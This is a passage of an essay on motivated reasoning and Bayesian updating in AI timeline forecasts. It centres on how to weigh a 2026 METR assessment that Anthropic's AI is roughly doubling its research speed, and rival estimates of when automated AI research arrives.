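Forecasters may also want credit for working on something important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. That would favour dates about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, and that non-experts' predictions looked almost the same. But as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered, they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Grace's correction includes new figures from Armstrong, based on an edited version of the same data:

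| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people who worked on AGI gave the nearest dates. A motive would explain that, but so would the fact that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes, makes the same point about AI forecasters in general. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and nobody can separate the two explanations without a record of what these people believed before they entered the field. The motive also fits badly with the boldest recent forecasts, because someone who names 2027 or 2028 will soon be proved right or wrong in public.

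AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. AI experts seem to fit that pattern, since they expect faster progress than the general public and are more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 73% of experts are positive about AI's effects on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. But many of the people with the shortest timelines, such as Kokotajlo, are also among the most worried, so wishful thinking about AI can't explain their forecasts. They could have a different motive for expecting AI soon, because a closer disaster makes a warning seem more urgent and the work of preventing it more important.

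### Reasons to want long timelines

People who fear AI have a reason to hope it comes late. Stanford HAI reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. A short timeline is therefore bad news for many workers. Thaler's later experiment suggests that a general dislike of bad news won't bias their forecasts much. A threat to one's own profession is more personal and may work more like bad news about one's intelligence, but none of these studies tested that.

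A forecaster may also choose a late date to sound reasonable. One reader of Alexander's review of Bio Anchors suspected that social pressure had more or less determined Cotra's answer in 2020. On this theory, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the dates respectable. The reader noted that her forecast later moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed the change mostly to further thinking.

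Alexander came to doubt this explanation. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose a different figure, and rounding the study's figure up instead of down would still have given dates much too late. The reader replied that her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions, any of which she could have changed in 2020.

Cotra's later revision is weak evidence of social pressure. AI was progressing faster than her model assumed, so someone honestly correcting mistakes would probably have moved in the same direction. She also revised her forecast before ChatGPT made short timelines much more popular. Cotra did suspect that social pressure had affected her shorter 2022 estimate, and if so, the pressure would have come from people who expected AI soon. Wanting to agree with respected colleagues can lengthen or shorten a forecast, depending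 on who the colleagues are.

### What a biased witness is worth

Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and an expert tells you that it will come by then. If the expert would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, your credence should rise to 80%. You then learn that the expert owns shares in an AI company, and you decide that such a person would say it 95% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.6, so your credence should fall to 61%.

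That fall of 19 points only takes back some of the weight you gave to the expert, so it isn't evidence against AGI by 2035. If you decide the expert would have said it either way, the ratio is 1 and you return to 50%. You would need a different reason to go below that. Testimony that goes against the expert's motive is also stronger evidence. If this shareholder had said that AGI would not come by 2035, your credence should have dropped to 11%, compared with 20% if the expert had no stake. By the same reasoning, Erdil's median of 2040 deserves some extra weight if you think working at Google DeepMind gives him a reason to prefer earlier dates.

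This discount applies when you rely on someone's word. If they give an argument you can check, their motive matters much less, though you should still ask what they might have left out. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that's impossible, they suggest asking whether you would find the prediction more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett.

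Motives are also easy to find on every side. A company employee may want investment, a safety researcher may want attention, and a professor may not want to look gullible. If you look for motives only in people whose timelines you dislike, you repeat the mistake of checking only unwelcome results.

### Which remedies work

Writing down a forecast is not enough to prevent motivated updating. Thaler's participants all committed to an answer before they saw the message, and they still trusted convenient messages more. Forecasters also need to write down how they will respond to each possible result, as Christiano did before the Olympiad bet, and which measure they will use. This prevents them from choosing a flattering description later and shows whether they would have counted every outcome as a success. They can still argue about whether the result happened or was properly measured, so they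 should also name the source they will use to decide. The case for these steps rests mainly on logic, because none of these experiments tested whether they reduce the bias.

Bets make people state a claim precisely and accept that they may lose. But paying people to be accurate does not reliably remove the bias. Möbius and colleagues used the same payment method as Coutts, which was designed to make honest answers the most profitable, and their participants still favoured good news about themselves. In the earlier finding, betting prices on Betfair moved closer to the Bayesian amount than volunteers' forecasts did, but this only weakly supports betting, because a market price combines many people's money and individual bettors could still be biased. A bet also gives the forecaster a new reason to want one answer, although the experiments on financial stakes suggest that a modest sum does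 little harm.

Forecasters can also ask how they would treat the same result if it favoured their rival. The robot task offers some indirect support for this, because people handled the same kind of evidence better when it wasn't about them. A forecaster could imitate that by imagining the result as news about a stranger's forecast. It is less certain that people can set aside their own stake this way, since in the experiment they had no stake in the robot's score.

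Better evidence supports letting outsiders check the work. Armstrong and Sotala published their data, which let Grace discover that their comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. They agreed with the correction, but the error had gone uncorrected for about four years. Outside scoring also gives forecasters feedback. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts need feedback to perform well and that AI forecasters rarely get it. Scorers have motives too, so rival forecasters should agree on the scorer and the rules before the results arrive. Even when the forecast is for a milestone in the 2040s, an outsider can check now whether the forecaster updated as promised on this year's results.

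## Counting the same evidence once: METR's November 2026 report

An outsider reviewing an update also has to check whether the forecaster counted the same evidence twice. When results arrive one after another, the forecaster should multiply their odds by each result's likelihood ratio, calculated given the earlier results.

Suppose two newspapers report that a bridge has closed. Each paper has a 60% chance of reporting a closure if the bridge has closed and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If each paper sent its own reporter, the two reports together have a ratio of 9, which raises the probability of a closure from 50% to 90%. If the second paper always copies the first, its report was certain to follow whether or not the bridge had closed, so it has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then still 3, which raises the probability only to 75%.

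Often you don't know whether the second paper copied the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did. Once the first report is out, the chance of a second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is open. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, the combined ratio for both reports is 4, and your credence should be 80%.

AI benchmarks are more like papers that copy each other, because a better model tends to score higher on all of them. If n scores are equally informative and normally distributed, and each pair has a correlation of ρ under every view you are comparing, together they are worth

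n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.8, ten benchmarks are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks is worth more than 1.25. You should therefore respond to ten records broken by one new model much as you would to one record. Forecasters who read the same reports and discuss them with each other also provide less evidence than their number suggests.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

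METR published its assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

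The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier rate. Anyone who had updated on the benchmarks in the index had already counted part of this evidence.

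The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

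The graph may also contain fewer independent data points than it appears to. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. dprkay also found that the data fitted a single jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but dprkay's fit combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay also raised the possibility that the whole pattern was noise that happened to match what people already expected.

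METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

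Lifland and colleagues' 1.7-fold speed-up from AI follows from these figures. If AI caused 80% of the 90% increase in speed, AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.32 with the estimate that includes all developers.

### What Anthropic had already said

In its August risk report, Anthropic had already described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, and that the company was less confident in its estimate than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

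METR also read a private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

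More public evidence followed the August report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had also published *When AI builds itself*, which puts lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times their earlier level, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

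METR's finding added something to these statements because outsiders had reason to distrust them. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its evidence inadequate. It thought the company's staff survey showed little, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. But METR's assessment wasn't fully independent of Anthropic, because the company supplied the data.

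Suppose you start at even odds on whether AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, and you think the company's statements are twice as likely if it is. Those statements raise your probability to 67%. If METR's finding were independent and four times as likely if AI is greatly speeding up research, it would raise your probability to 89%. But if the same flaws in the data could have misled both Anthropic and METR, the finding might be only twice as likely once you account for Anthropic's statements, and your probability should rise only to 80%.

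### The largest update open to each reader

A reader who gave METR's finding a probability of p just before it came out could raise their credence in any view by at most a factor of 1/p. The table applies this limit to the forecast that SAR will arrive by the end of 2027, for readers who started at 3% and 20%.

| Probability given to the finding | Largest multiplier | Highest credence from 3% | Highest credence from 20% |
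|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 10% | 67% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 3.75% | 25% |

A reader who gave the finding an 80% chance and then raised their credence in SAR from 20% to 50% made a mistake. Someone who gave the finding a 4% chance could correctly make the same update, but only if they thought the finding was much more likely with SAR on its way than without. If they thought the finding had a 10% chance with SAR on its way, their new credence should be 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.04, or 50%. If they thought it had a 5% chance in that case, their new credence should be 25%.

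One reader could also have given all three probabilities at different times. Somebody who gave the finding 4% in August might have given it 30% by October, after reading the Opus 5.5 documentation. The largest multiplier for the whole period was 25, but the earlier evidence accounted for a factor of up to 7.5, which left only 3.3 for METR's report. If the reader updated in September and then treated METR's finding as if its probability were still 4%, they would count September's evidence twice.

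### When a result surprises the model

In August, the speed-up implied by METR's report had a probability of less than 4% under Kokotajlo's model, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for SAR was February 2027. They then also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which moved the dates later because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the runs that had reached 1.7.

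Keeping the matching runs is a legitimate way to update, because it applies Bayes' rule within the model, treating each run as a hypothesis. But it assumes that some of the runs are right, and a surprise this large is also evidence about the model itself.

For illustration, suppose you had 70% credence in the model, which gave the result 4%, and 30% in some rival that gave it 20%. After the result,

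P(model | result) = (0.7 × 0.04) / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.32

Suppose the matching runs give SAR a 90% chance in 2027, and the rival, updated on the same result, gives it 40%. The weighted average is 56%, compared with 90% from the matching runs alone. The few matching runs may have produced the right speed-up for the wrong reasons, so a date calculated from them deserves less trust than it would if the model had given the result a high probability.

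A surprise counts against a model only if some rival gave the result a higher probability. Forecasters rarely have a fully specified rival, so Lifland and colleagues looked for parameters and structural assumptions that could explain the failure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler methods, so their forecast didn't depend entirely on the model that had just failed:

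| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
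| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | some time in 2027 |
| Keep the model runs that match METR's 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The six dates are close, but they are not independent. The research taste method is a simplified version of the main model, and two of the methods can use the same reports from Anthropic's staff. If the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, both methods give dates that are too early.

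All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Lifland gave the less advanced Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which suggests he gave SAR no more than about 20% by the end of 2027. For one result to raise that from 20% to over 50%, he would have to have given the result less than a 40% chance beforehand. If he agreed with the model, he gave it well under 40%. The authors also cite several other pieces of evidence, though METR's report was the largest.

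They also calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In a finding updated in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put measured progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Both results can be right, because the earlier figure averages many quantities and the new one covers only AI's contribution to research.

### What is left to learn from the AI Futures post

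Someone who has already updated on METR's report should update only slightly on the AI Futures post, because METR's findings made AI Futures likely to shorten its timelines whether or not SAR was really coming in 2027. Suppose the chance of such a post was 90% if SAR was coming in 2027 and 80% if it wasn't. The post then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises a credence of 30% to 32.5%. Treating the post as an independent report with a ratio of 4 would raise it to 63%.

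A reader can still learn from the post. Converting a speed-up into a date takes several steps, so a reader who gets a different date from the same finding may discover a mistake in their own reasoning. Anthropic's automation figures are also new evidence for anyone who hadn't seen them. The 4% shows that the model behind the August dates did badly, which is a reason to trust those dates less.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published four days before the AI Futures post, is not independent evidence either. Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. All these people have short timelines, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

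### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Cotra argues that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by much more than two times to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Further progress also takes more work as people use up the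 easier ideas, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up would have to be about ten times.

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff reported an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. Cotra found that this matched her estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff answered them with emoji reactions, and METR had warned in May that such surveys are unreliable.

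Greenblatt would radically shorten his timelines if AI produced a fourfold gain in productivity. The April Redwood Research post defines this to mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff could do four hours' work in every hour. Anyone who accepts Cotra's estimate of ten has strong reason to apply Greenblatt's rule.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli did not accept it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, began by conceding that an earlier article of Tadepalli's had largely endorsed METR's findings, using a sevenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Tadepalli then worked out what a sevenfold speed-up would imply in a model of Greenblatt's, where

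progress from better methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes labour seven times as fast, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Anthropic could then lose 91% of its experimental compute and still progress as fast as it would with all of that compute and no AI. Tadepalli suspected that few Anthropic researchers would agree that AI helped that much.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, about how much of their team's compute they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median answer was 30%. In the same equation, this implies that AI made their work only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that it would speed up overall progress by about 10–12%, and thought the true figure was higher, but not much higher. This seems a better way to ask, because researchers have to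 compare AI with something they would miss. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over no AI, and OpenAI may have gained less than Anthropic.

### Other explanations of the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but according to Tadepalli it did not rule out growth in experimental compute. If experimental compute were at twice its usual trend, overall progress in Greenblatt's model would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI, so AI would have to explain a factor of only about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

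Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. That is plausible, but METR's guess of 80% came from people who had seen more of the company's data. The difference matters for the AI Futures revision because, with a share of 50%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.45, which would have been less surprising under their model than 1.7.

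Tadepalli also argues that the report is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether AI will then quickly surpass experts in every other field. Suppose you raise your credence in SAR by the end of 2027 from 20% to 50%, and you think there is a 40% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow before 2028 if SAR arrived. Your credence in the second milestone should rise from 8% to 20%, but METR's report gives you no reason to change the 40%. Lifland and colleagues give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028.

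Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from other companies, which makes it less likely to repeat evidence already in Anthropic's index. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. That would be odd if AI's help with research decided which company led. Naam found that OpenAI's task horizon on real internal work had grown much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from benchmarks would predict. Both findings make it less likely that the whole industry is speeding up as fast as METR reported for Anthropic, though neither shows that METR was wrong about Anthropic itself. A forecaster who updated on METR's report should update on these findings too.

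### Evidence that readers cannot see

The material Anthropic redacted from METR's report is the hardest part to weigh. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could help other AI developers go faster. Cotra reports that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the current acceleration.

You can still update on METR's conclusion by treating it as testimony. The conclusion already reflects the hidden evidence, so adding that evidence separately would count it twice. Suppose the public figures alone justify a likelihood ratio of 2, and METR's overall conclusion justifies a ratio of 5. The total is 5, not 10, because the conclusion also reflects the public figures. The hidden evidence contributed a factor of 2.5.

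Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that a stronger case exists than the one it could publish. This may be true, but your trust in METR limits how far a hidden case can move you. Say you think there is a 30% chance that something went wrong, such as misleading data, and that METR would then have reached this conclusion half the time whatever the truth. Even if METR is otherwise always right, the ratio is

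(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7

No amount of hidden evidence can raise it further for you, though it might properly make METR's own staff much more confident.

The redacted evidence may also be less decisive than readers imagine. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The team's disagreement about the overall conclusion is consistent with that.

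The public part of the report would be misleading if Anthropic had hidden only the evidence against acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did redact the analysis of bottlenecks, but its stated reason would apply equally to evidence of acceleration, because a rival could learn as much from a list of successes as from a list of bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions, so redaction could distort what readers saw without changing what METR concluded. Anthropic's power to refuse requests is a greater concern, because it could have affected what METR saw.

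Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful reading is a less likely explanation for the result. Agreement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is less reassuring. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he had access to the same data. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

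### Whether to make an overdue update

Mowshowitz made only minor updates after METR's report, having already made major ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked people who had changed their minds, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" He thought they should have made many of their updates months earlier.

The question is useful, but it invites hindsight bias, so an honest answer needs a probability from before 5 November. Someone who says they gave a doubling 80% should also say how far they would have lengthened their timeline if METR had found little acceleration. That change should have been four times as large as their update on the doubling. Tadepalli calls people's updates on AI progress "suspiciously asymmetric", and comparing the two updates is one way to check for this.

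Mowshowitz has good evidence that part of the update was overdue, because anyone can look up when Anthropic published its figures. But it was reasonable to discount a company's claims about itself until an outsider had examined them. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A large update doesn't by itself prove an earlier mistake, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen one time in 25.

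It is still right to update on evidence you initially ignored. Suppose you gave SAR in 2027 a 20% chance in August, then ignored the September news, which had a likelihood ratio of 4. METR's report has a ratio of 1.5 given that news, so your odds should now be 1:4 × 4 × 1.5, or 3:2, which is 60%. Updating on the report alone would take you only to 27%, but your credence should reflect all the evidence you have, including the September news.

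You do need to credit each part of the move to the right evidence. If you believe METR's report alone took you from 20% to 60%, you will give it a likelihood ratio of 6. You might then tell a colleague who updated in September and was already at 50% to go to 86%, when they should go to 60%. If many people update late, a report can look far more informative than it was, and people who updated on time may feel pressure to update again.

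Late updaters can also overshoot. Mowshowitz, who says he had already made his large updates, puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures forecasters, who updated in November, now think it likely. They may have better reasons, but Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. A forecaster who is catching up should list the evidence they missed, give each item a ratio, with METR's report last, and accept the resulting credence, even if it is lower than the one they felt when they read the news.
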